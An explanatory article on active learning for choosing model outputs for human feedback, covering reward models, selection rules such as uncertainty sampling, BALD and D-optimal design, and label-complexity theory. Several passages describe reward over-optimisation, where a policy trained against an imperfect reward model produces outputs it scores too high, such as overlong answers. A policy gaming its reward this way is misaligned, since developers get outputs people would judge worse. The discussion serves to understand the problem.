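# Learning to predict human judgements from a fixed number of labels, and whether the method carries over to choosing model outputs for human feedback

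## Two problems: predicting a person's judgements and choosing outputs to be judged

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program picks the examples that a person will label. A label is a judgement about an item, such as that a message is spam or that a photograph shows a cat. Labels are seldom free, even though unlabelled items often are. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the field's key hypothesis as that a learner will perform better with less training data if it chooses the data itself.

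Developers of language models seem to face much the same choice. A model can write any number of answers, but people have time to judge only a small share of them, so developers must decide which ones to send. Whether active learning also saves labels there depends on how the two problems are structured.

### The pool-based loop

Take a woman with 10,000 unsorted e-mails who wants a program to predict which of them she would call important. She is willing to judge 200. The 10,000 messages are the pool, the 200 judgements are the label budget, and the model that learns to predict her verdicts is a response predictor. The work then goes in a loop:

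1. She labels a starting set of 20 messages, and the program trains a first predictor on them.
2. The predictor gives every remaining message a probability of being important. A formula, the selection rule, turns these predictions into a score for how useful a label would be.
3. She labels the 20 messages with the highest scores.
4. The program trains a new predictor on all the labels so far and goes back to step 2, until she has used up her 200 judgements. Here that takes nine rounds.

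*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes almost the same loop for classifying the titles of newswire stories, but repeats it for as long as the person labelling is willing to continue. Later versions, such as the one in *PromptAL* (2025), fix the total number of labels and divide it by the batch size to get the number of rounds.

The random baseline spends the same labelling budget on messages drawn at random from the same pool. Lewis and Gale argued that this works badly when the class of interest is rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class and the budget is 500 labels, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a random sample will contain no member of the class, and a predictor cannot learn to recognise the class from such a sample. Selection can also help when classes are not rare. In Settles's example of telling posts about baseball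 from posts about hockey, 30 chosen labels gave an accuracy of 0.810 and 30 random ones gave 0.730. The correct label there was the newsgroup a post came from, so it did not depend on anyone's judgement.

The usual set-up also assumes that the starting set, the pool and the test items all come from one probability distribution, which *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) states explicitly. For the e-mail predictor, this means assuming that next month's messages will resemble the ones in the pool.

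How much a new label helps depends on why the predictor is uncertain. Suppose it gives an invitation to a school play a 50 per cent chance of being important. If the training data contained no such invitations, a few labelled ones will resolve the uncertainty. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes. If the woman instead calls such messages important on Mondays and unimportant on Fridays, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and further labels will not remove it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes active learning as an attempt to reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly. But the prediction is 50 per cent in both cases, and a rule that cannot distinguish them may use up its labels on messages that the woman judges inconsistently.

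### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn people's judgements into a training signal for a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

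Most of the judgements are preference comparisons, in which a rater sees one prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

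A reward model is a response predictor for comparisons like this one. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an output. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired contests, links these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The formula converts this difference of 1 into a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the Zuma answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would also produce 73 per cent, so comparisons determine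 only the differences between scores.

The score then replaces the rater's judgement. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes outputs. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the scores are imperfect, developers subtract a penalty from the average score and maximise the result. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to that model.

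*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a stand-in for r from the penalised objective. This stand-in is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the starting model's.

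### A "human predictor" in 2018

In an early experiment, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used a response predictor alongside a model that kept changing. Their paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposes a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to answer or even check. In this method, iterated amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful for the next, harder question.

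Doing this by hand for every training question would be too much work for any expert. So the three trained a second model, the "human predictor", on records of the expert's decisions about which subquestion to ask next and what to answer at the end. The predictor then did the splitting and combining for most of the training data.

The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 elements and has to work out where an element ends up after many repetitions of the shuffle. The expert asks where the element ends up after half as many repetitions, then asks the same question again starting from that position. The predictor needed from 6,000 queries (for evaluating chains of assignments) to 24,000 (for finding shortest paths in a graph). Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn such puzzles.

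That large saving arose because splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it. Active selection played no part, since the researchers drew questions at random from a fixed distribution. A hand-coded algorithm also played the expert in place of a human, so the counts are weak evidence of how many labels it takes to predict a person's judgements. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need far more labels.

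Christiano and colleagues noted that the predictor has to predict how the expert will respond to the model's subanswers, which change as the model learns, from gibberish at the start to correct results of long computations. They therefore kept collecting the expert's decisions and updating the predictor throughout training. However, their model was trained only to imitate the answers that the predictor helped to assemble, not to produce outputs that a predictor would score highly. They suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function and maximise it, as Christiano and other colleagues had done with people's comparisons in 2017.

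### Where the two problems differ

Choosing outputs for feedback differs from the e-mail case in four ways. The first is that people usually judge a pair of outputs, so a selection rule has to choose a prompt and two of its outputs. With 10,000 prompts and eight outputs for each, there are 28 possible pairs per prompt and 280,000 in all. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, but that each comparison provides relatively little information. It shows which output the person preferred, but not by how much or why.

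Raters also disagree more about whether an answer is too blunt than about whether a post is about baseball, because bluntness is more a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the things that vary between raters, but the standard Bradley-Terry fit treats all raters as one rater with one scale. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on asking about pairs with nearly equal scores, on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous and so their labels are informative. This reasoning is sound if raters share a scale and choose with some noise, since the answer to a lopsided pair is predictable. But if raters want different things, a close pair may just be one they will keep disagreeing about.

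Many experiments avoid this difficulty because their labels come from a simulated rater, a model or formula that stands in for the person. In the main tests of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the rater always prefers whichever of two behaviours has the higher total reward. In a test with preference labels from a crowd, no method's active variant beat its random variant. No method predicted the crowd's labels well, so the cause may be the predictors or the labels as much as the selection.

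Settles notes that researchers usually assume a closed pool, which does not change during labelling. Some feedback work fits that assumption. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which has only a preference dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers further comparisons adaptively. In online RLHF, the pool can consist of outputs from the current policy (on-policy outputs), so it changes whenever the policy is updated. A label collected early may therefore concern a kind of answer that the policy no longer gives.

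Finally, the woman only consults her e-mail predictor, and her correspondents do not rewrite their messages to suit it, whereas training changes a policy to suit its reward model. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 outputs correctly but scores the remaining one far too high, above all the rest. Someone who consults it about randomly drawn outputs will meet the error once in a thousand times, but a policy trained to produce the top-scoring output will produce that output every time. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that what matters is the predictor's error on the outputs that optimisation selects, and that good average accuracy on existing comparisons does not bound this error.

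### Three ways of leaving the pool

So a reward model will often have to judge items unlike the ones it learned from. Any such difference is called distribution shift, and its source matters a good deal.

Natural shift occurs when the items to be judged change for reasons unrelated to the predictor, such as new users, new topics or different kinds of request. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, uses one dataset of 115,396 training comparisons about helpfulness and another of 42,254 about harmlessness. A predictor trained on the helpfulness comparisons may have seen few cases in which a refusal was the better reply.

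Training the policy also changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on outputs like those in its training comparisons and how well it does so on the optimised policy's outputs. For instance, if longer answers tended to win in the training data, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the policy may then write answers longer than any that a rater saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of the old kind of output may fail to lead to the best policy, because once the policy has changed, a reward model fitted to the old outputs is generally no longer the best available fit to the new ones. The argument applies to reward models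 that cannot represent people's preferences exactly, which presumably includes all real ones.

The damage is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from a changing policy. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy had found answers that exploited the reward. Those answers could be checked against a key, so the result may not extend to matters of taste.

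The third departure is deliberate search, in which a person or a program looks for adversarial outputs, meaning outputs that the predictor misjudges. A policy can also produce such outputs without anyone intending it, and when its predicted score keeps rising while the quality that people would report falls, this is called over-optimisation. These outputs are a particular problem for active learning. Lewis and Gale observed that, without labels, one has to use the classifier itself to guess which examples it is getting wrong. A rule that selects the outputs the predictor is most uncertain about will therefore miss those it misjudges with full confidence.

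### Four tests of transfer

The claim that active learning "works" for human feedback can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

1. *Does selection beat the random baseline on the same pool, at an equal number of labels?* The baseball example passes this test. For language models the pool should consist of outputs that developers would really have to choose among. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selection with random choice at matched budgets on such a pool, the current policy's own outputs, and asks whether a pool that is already rich leaves selection much to add.

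2. *Does the advantage hold on shifted items?* A predictor can gain accuracy on ordinary outputs and none on the outputs of a later policy, or on those that somebody has found by looking for its mistakes. A pass on one kind of shift does not imply a pass on another.

3. *Does the policy come out better?* A better predictor is only a means to this, and the link is loose. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* the more accurate reward turned only partly into a better policy, because on some groups of answers neither it nor its weaker rival gave the policy much usable signal.

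4. *Does a gain remain after the cost of selection?* Somebody has to generate the candidate outputs, score them all and retrain the predictor between batches. The labels may cost more as well. Settles reports, from four datasets with real annotation costs, that the effort can vary considerably from item to item, and that methods which ignore this may do no better than random choice. If raters need 90 seconds for a pair that the rule has picked and 60 for a random one, a rule that cuts the number of labels by a third saves no time at all.

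## How selection rules decide what to label

Selection rules differ in how they turn a predictor's output into a score, and so in the kind of item they favour.

One small example separates most of them. Suppose a developer has trained four reward models on the same comparisons and can afford one more label. There are three pairs of outputs to choose from. For each pair, every member of this committee of four gives a probability that raters will prefer the first output:

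- Pair A: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.
- Pair B: 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9.
- Pair C: 0.95 from all four members, although raters would in fact prefer the second output.

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule labels the items whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Lewis and Gale gave it the name uncertainty sampling in 1994. Other papers state it as choosing the item with the highest entropy. For a question with two possible answers, the entropy in bits is

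H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so both versions rank the items in the same order. For a reward model, a probability near 0.5 means that the two outputs have nearly equal scores, so the rule favours such pairs.

Uncertainty sampling is attractive because it needs only one predictor. Lewis and Gale proposed it as a practical replacement for an older method, query by committee, and accepted that a single classifier tends to understate the true uncertainty. In the example, the average prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, so each scores the full 1 bit and the rule ranks them equally. Pair C scores 0.286 bits and ranks last.

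Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that in many datasets people are about equally inconsistent on every item. Ranking items by total uncertainty then gives nearly the same order as ranking them by epistemic uncertainty, the part that labels can remove. But in their own data, comparisons between summaries, they judged that inconsistency varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the epistemic part.

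### Query by committee

The older method measures disagreement between models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains an even number of models on the same data and requests a label for an item when half of them put it in one class and half in the other.

They illustrate the idea with the game of high-low. One player hides a number between 0 and 1. The other names a number and learns whether the hidden one is higher or lower. Suppose the answers so far have narrowed the range to an interval 0.01 wide. A number named at random will fall outside it 99 times in 100, and the answer will then reveal nothing new. Naming the midpoint always halves the interval, which yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. A committee approximates the midpoint without anyone calculating it. Each member is a guess drawn at random from the interval, so a number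 with half the guesses on either side lies near the middle.

The analysis assumes that the answers contain no errors and that some setting of the model would reproduce all of them, but human raters' answers meet neither condition. Finding items to label also takes longer as the committee members improve, because Seung and colleagues' method draws items at random until the members disagree about one. If they disagree about one output in 1,000, a developer has to generate and score about 1,000 outputs to find a useful one.

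When the members give probabilities, disagreement can be a matter of degree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a committee of reward models on people's comparisons of short video clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. They drew a large number of pairs of clips, calculated every member's prediction for each pair, and sent the pairs with the highest variance to a person. For m members with predictions p₁ to pₘ and average p̄, the variance is

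V = (1/m) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The variance is 0.16 in pair B, where every prediction lies 0.4 from the average, and zero in pairs A and C. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the expected value of the information in each answer. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, so their predictions could not go below 0.05 or above 0.95. Pair C is at the upper limit.

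The variance of the scores and the variance of the probabilities can select different pairs of outputs for labelling. Suppose two members predict score gaps of 4 and 8 for one pair, and −1 and 1 for another. The variance of the score gap, which Liu and colleagues list among the common rules, would choose the first pair because its predicted gaps are further apart. But the Bradley-Terry formula turns gaps of 4 and 8 into probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so the members hardly differ about which output wins. They favour different outputs in the second pair, so the variance of the probabilities would choose that one.

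### Mutual information

Variance is a convenient measure of disagreement, but it does not measure how useful a label would be. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) choose the item whose label will, on average, most reduce the entropy of the model's parameters, meaning the uncertainty about which parameter values are right.

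Calculating this directly is expensive. The program would have to update the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which for 10,000 pairs means 20,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry: the information that an answer carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the answer. The second quantity requires only the members' current predictions:

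I = H(p̄) − (1/m) Σ H(pᵢ)

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average of the members' own entropies. For pair B, the first term is 1 bit. Each member predicts 0.1 or 0.9, either of which has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the difference is 0.531 bits. For pair A, every member predicts 0.5, so both terms are 1 bit and the difference is 0. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the rule to classifying galaxies, describes the items it favours as those on which models confidently disagree.

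The same paper by Houlsby and colleagues extends the rule to preferences. It treats each pair as a single item whose hidden value is the difference between its two scores, so the formula for yes-or-no labels applies unchanged.

BALD chooses labels that reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, but these labels may not improve the predictions that are needed. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters from uncertainty about those predictions. For example, labelling a sonnet in Latin may greatly reduce uncertainty about a reward model's parameters without improving its judgements on coding questions. A rule that targets useful predictions has to specify which inputs the model will face, which BALD does not do. If the policy is changing, a developer would need to specify the outputs that its next version will produce.

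### Thompson sampling and the largest predicted gap

Another family of rules comes from dueling bandit problems, in which a program tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and learning which one wins. It must divide its choices between options that already look good and options that might turn out better.

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, randomly draws one plausible version of the predictor and acts as if it were correct. Gleave and Irving's version picks a committee member at random and selects the item for which that member predicts the highest reward. This often selects items with a high average predicted reward, but also items whose reward is uncertain enough that some members predict a high one.

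Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, adapt the idea to pairs. Their committee gives each output a range of scores, which runs from the average minus β standard deviations to the average plus β standard deviations. The multiplier β sets how wide the ranges are. Suppose four answers to one prompt have these ranges:

- W: 2.8 to 3.2
- X: 1.5 to 3.5
- Y: −0.3 to 0.3
- Z: −3.5 to −0.5

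Double Thompson sampling draws a score for each answer from its range and picks the answer with the highest score, then redraws until a different answer has the highest score. Here it will nearly always compare W with X, the two candidates for best answer. Melikidze and colleagues propose two alternatives. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks one answer by the highest draw and the other by the lowest, so here it compares W or X with Z. DeltaUCB deterministically chooses the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the top of one answer's range minus the bottom of another's. Here it chooses X and Z, with a gap of 7.

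These two rules select pairs with a predictable winner because they rest on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that when comparisons train a policy, the difference in quality between the two outputs matters more than how good either one is. A wide gap gives the policy a clear example of better and worse, whereas a near-tie gives it a noisy one. A pair can therefore be useful for training a policy even when its label would do little to improve a predictor.

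The simplest rule of this kind ignores uncertainty and picks the pair with the largest |r(A) − r(B)|. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) calls it maximum difference. It resembles relevance sampling, in which people label the texts that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the class. Lewis and Gale, who compared their own method with relevance sampling, warned that relevance sampling works less well as the classifier improves and tends to select redundant examples.

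### The confident mistake

The main scores for the three pairs are as follows. The last row converts the average prediction back into a Bradley-Terry score gap.

| Score | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Predicted score gap | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |

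Uncertainty sampling gives A and B the same score. Variance and mutual information both pick B, which is a sensible use of the label if A really is a toss-up. Of these four scores, only the predicted gap picks C.

Yet the committee has most to learn from pair C. Once the rater chose the second output, the Bradley-Terry fit would give each member a training penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.69 for either answer on pair A. Entropy and mutual information do not reflect this because they are forecasts that the program makes from the committee's own probabilities. Those probabilities give that choice only a 5 per cent chance, and it would not show any member to be better than the others.

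The largest-gap rule picks C because the prediction is extreme, without detecting that it is wrong. The rule would also pick a correct prediction of 0.95. If a pool held 1,000 pairs predicted at 0.95 and the predictions were well calibrated, 950 of the labels would confirm them. Random choice has a one-in-three chance of picking C, a better chance than the committee rules have.

DeltaUCB does not reliably pick C either. The members' gaps for pair B are −2.2 and 2.2, so its optimistic gap is at least 2.2 times β. If the members agree on the scores of both outputs in C, C's optimistic gap is 2.94 for any β, so DeltaUCB picks B once β exceeds about 1.3.

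Rules can also work in stages. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule that first selects candidates by the policy's uncertainty and then filters them by the margin between predicted rewards. The second stage applies only to candidates that pass the first, so the rule can miss mistakes that the policy makes confidently.

### How much one comparison reveals

The rules so far use only predictions. Optimal experimental design, an older approach from statistics, also considers the characteristics of the two outputs. It starts from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate a model's parameters from an observation.

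Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of an output's features, r = η·φ, where φ is the list of features and η the list of weights to learn. Write Δ for the difference between the features of the two outputs. The Bradley-Terry probability that the first one wins is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η·Δ))

Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first output and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the rater's answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). A small change in the weights changes p at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, so the slope of this logarithm is

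y(1 − p)Δ − (1 − y)pΔ = (y − p)Δ

The Fisher information is the average of this slope multiplied by its own transpose. Only y is random, and the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer. So one comparison contributes

I = p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

Here ΔΔᵀ, the outer product, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th.

The two factors favour different pairs. The first is largest when p is 0.5, so it favours pairs with close scores. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The second factor grows with the difference between the outputs. Two answers that differ by one comma will have close scores, but a rater's choice between them shows almost nothing about what raters value.

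In a case with one feature and a weight of 1, a feature difference of 0.5 gives an information of 0.06, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a difference of 6 gives 0.09. Information peaks near a difference of 2.4, where the probability is about 0.92. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose near-ties, where the probability is close to 0.5.

With several features, the conflict can disappear. Say the features are accuracy and politeness, each with a weight of 1, and one answer is 3 points more accurate but 3 points less polite than the other. The scores tie, so p is 0.5, yet the feature difference is large. The rater's choice then shows how people trade accuracy against politeness. The most informative comparisons are between two very different answers with nearly equal scores.

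### D-optimal design

Because each comparison contributes a matrix, a rule has to turn the total into one number. D-optimal design, whose foundations *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* traces to work by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1960, uses the determinant. It chooses the batch of pairs that maximises

det( Σ p̂(1 − p̂) ΔΔᵀ )

where p̂ is the current model's prediction. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights that remain plausible after labelling.

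Selecting pairs by the determinant favours variety. Suppose there are two features, only two pairs can be labelled, and every prediction is 0.5. In some pairs the items differ only in the first feature, by 2, and in others only in the second, by 1. Labelling two pairs of the first kind gives a determinant of 0, because the second feature's weight is left undetermined. Labelling one of each kind gives 0.25, even though the pair that differs in the second feature carries less information on its own.

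Shen and colleagues use this rule in two forms. The basic form uses only the new batch, while the "past-aware" form adds the information from earlier labels. If the program requests one more label, the past-aware determinant is multiplied by 1 + p̂(1 − p̂)v, where v is the estimated variance of the pair's score gap. The rule therefore favors a pair whose outcome is unpredictable and whose score gap is still poorly known. Pair B meets both conditions. For pair C, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for A and B, so C can match either one only if the variance of its score gap is more than five times as large.

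Selection rules differ according to their aim. A design-matrix rule omits p̂(1 − p̂) and spreads the feature differences as widely as possible, so it needs no predictions. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction. Some methods choose the rater as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the shared scores. In these models, a rater with twice the usual number supplies four times as much information on an evenly matched pair.

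In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs consider how uncertain the estimated gap in quality between two outputs is, but not how large the gap is. If the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, the first output is almost certainly better. If it is 0.25, give or take 0.75, the margin of error is smaller, but either output could be better. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule therefore subtracts the size of the estimated gap from its margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.5, so the rule chooses the second pair to label.

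This rule is right if the goal is to name the winner of every pair. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score, because training balances a gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That size may be uncertain even when the winner of a pair is settled.

Applying any of these designs to a language model requires an approximation, since its reward is not a weighted sum of simple features. Shen and colleagues use the inputs to the reward model's last layer as the features and treat the earlier layers as fixed during selection. They suspect this works because a language model's internal representations are already nearly linearly related to the reward. Liu and colleagues caution that such methods rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

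### Labelling in batches

Retraining a large model after every label would take too long, so developers usually collect labels in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the usual shortcut for choosing a batch is to score each item separately and take the highest-scoring ones, which treats the batch's score as the sum of the individual scores.

Similar items get similar scores, so adding the scores can count the same information more than once. If the pool contains ten near-copies of pair B, each scores 0.531 bits and the sum is 5.31 bits. But the four members split into only two groups on these pairs, so the ten labels together can supply at most one bit, enough to identify which group is right.

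BatchBALD instead calculates the mutual information between the parameters and all the answers in the batch jointly. Two copies of pair B score 0.742 bits this way, while adding their separate scores gives 1.062 bits. The second copy adds only 0.211 bits, so a different pair with a lower individual score could easily be the better choice.

Lewis and Gale used a simpler safeguard against duplicates, taking half of each batch from items with predicted probabilities just above 0.5 and half from items just below. This normally limits exact duplicates to at most half the batch. Coreset methods go further and look for a small set of items such that a model trained on them would closely match one trained on the full dataset.

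D-optimal design favors varied batches, but finding the best batch exactly is rarely feasible. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 500 prompts with ten outputs each produced 22,500 possible pairs per round, and the number of possible batches is far larger. They estimate how much the determinant for the whole pool depends on each pair and take the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast but gives less protection against redundancy, because two copies of a pair have the same effect on the determinant and can both end up in the batch.

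### Where the committee comes from

Committee rules need several predictors that fit the known labels but make different predictions where those labels don't determine the answer. This is easy to do with small classifiers, but for a language model with billions of parameters, the resources needed for each extra member influence how the method is designed.

The most direct method is to train an ensemble of separate models. Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and trained all of each copy's parameters on human comparisons. For each copy, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, with equal chance, so the copy learned from about half of them. An ensemble of ten requires training and storing ten full models.

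Melikidze and colleagues keep one pretrained network frozen and train only a set of small networks, or heads, on top of it. The pretrained network processes a prompt and an output once to produce a list of numbers, which each head turns into a score. The average of the scores is the reward estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

Two extra terms in the training objective keep that standard deviation meaningful. The first term pulls scores towards zero. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so without this term two heads could predict the same preferences while one scored every output 100 points higher, and the standard deviation would wrongly suggest enormous uncertainty. The second term keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so that the heads do not all converge on one solution. If every head predicted 0.5 whenever it lacked data, an unfamiliar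 pair would look exactly like pair A, and mutual information would give it a score of zero even though a label would help.

Dropout can turn a single network into a committee. It switches off a random share of the network's units, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on when making predictions, each run gives a slightly different answer, and the runs serve as the committee's members. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* notes that people often use BALD this way even though the model's updates are not Bayesian. The BALD formula then measures how much the runs vary, which may differ from how much information a label would provide.

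A selection rule can use the Fisher information to estimate uncertainty without a committee. The inverse of the Fisher information approximates the uncertainty in the last-layer weights, which a program can use to calculate the variance of any score gap. Shen and colleagues point out that when this uncertainty follows a normal distribution, reducing its entropy amounts to D-optimal design. In that case, choosing what to label by mutual information serves the same aim as choosing by D-optimality.

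### Why members may err alike

Disagreement is useful only if it tends to be high where the committee is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this with a simulated rater. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons and used its probabilities to generate new labels, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. Then they trained committees on part of this data and compared each committee's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for a committee of three and 0.36 for one of 42. Even the best committee's disagreement accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

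Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which also leaves the members little room to differ. Gleave and Irving suggest training several distinct language models, perhaps smaller ones, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for instance with dropout. They did not test these suggestions, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

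The problem is probably worse with small heads on a frozen network. If the network produces almost the same numbers for an answer with a genuine citation and one with an invented citation, the heads have almost no information to distinguish them, and adding more heads does not provide it.

The labels can also cause a shared mistake. If longer answers won nearly every comparison, resampling does not help, because length still predicts the winner in each member's sample and every member may learn to reward it. All four members could then return 0.95 for a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one, as in pair C. Separately pretrained models might make the same mistake, since they would learn from the same comparisons.

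## What proofs say about saving labels

Mathematicians have proved that active learning can cut the number of labels needed a hundredfold when the rater never makes a mistake. Much of the later theory is about how much of this saving remains when raters make mistakes.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose a rater calls an answer too long whenever it passes a certain length. A developer who doesn't know the cutoff wants a predictor that is wrong about at most one answer in 1,000. After the rater labels random answers, the developer knows only that the cutoff lies between the longest accepted answer and the shortest rejected one. Narrowing that gap to about a thousandth of the pool takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

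A program that chooses its questions can sort the pool by length and repeatedly ask about the item in the middle of the uncertain part. Each answer halves that part, so ten answers shrink it by a factor of 1,024. The number of labels required to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε when they are chosen at random and as log(1/ε) when the program chooses them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this difference as an exponential speedup.

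The speedup depends on which answers the rater objects to, as well as on the rater's consistency. If a rater objects only to answers in one narrow band of lengths, that band might contain 2 in every 1,000 answers. Until the program picks an answer inside the band, the rater will label every answer "acceptable", which doesn't show where the band is. Finding it will usually take hundreds of labels, whether the program chooses the answers or draws them at random. A developer looking for a rare kind of bad output may have the same problem.

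### How noise shrinks the saving

Let v be the error rate of the best predictor that the developer's type of model could produce. v includes errors from the raters' inconsistency and from any failure of the model to fit their judgements. Let e be the error that the developer will accept beyond v. Theorists call the setting agnostic if they assume nothing about where the errors come from.

In the worst case, random labelling needs on the order of v/e² labels, and any active method needs at least about v²/e². With v at 0.3 and e at 0.02, random labelling needs about 750 labels and an active method at least about 225. Active labelling can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 1/v, which is roughly three here. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) proves the v²/e² rate even for a program that can request an example of a given class, a more powerful query than requesting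 one item's label.

A small example shows where the two rates come from. Suppose 10 per cent of answers concern a disputed topic, on which raters accept an answer 55 per cent of the time, and raters agree about everything else. The best predictor accepts the disputed answers and is wrong about 45 per cent of them, so its overall error, v, is 0.045. A predictor that rejects the disputed answers is wrong about them 55 per cent of the time, which raises the overall error by 0.01. Telling which predictor is better, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 270 labels on the disputed topic. A program that can identify the topic needs only those labels, but one that chooses answers at random needs about 2,700, because only a tenth of its labels fall on the topic.

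The saving is tenfold rather than the 22-fold that 1/v suggests, because the rates leave out constant factors. These constants matter more when noise is high. For v to reach 0.3 in an example of this kind, the disputed answers would have to make up at least 60 per cent of the pool, so concentrating on them would reduce the number of labels by a factor of 1.7 at most.

The rates also leave out the dimension d, which measures how flexible the type of predictor is. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives the rate for random labels as dv/e², and d multiplies the active rate too, so it cancels from their ratio. But the usual guarantees for active methods contain another factor, the disagreement coefficient. This is the ratio of the share of items on which nearly-best predictors disagree to those predictors' distance from the best one. For length cutoffs the coefficient is 2, since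 cutoffs within 1 per cent of the best disagree on only about 2 per cent of answers. For narrow bands it can run into the hundreds, because the band could be anywhere. Once the coefficient reaches 1/v, these guarantees no longer imply any saving.

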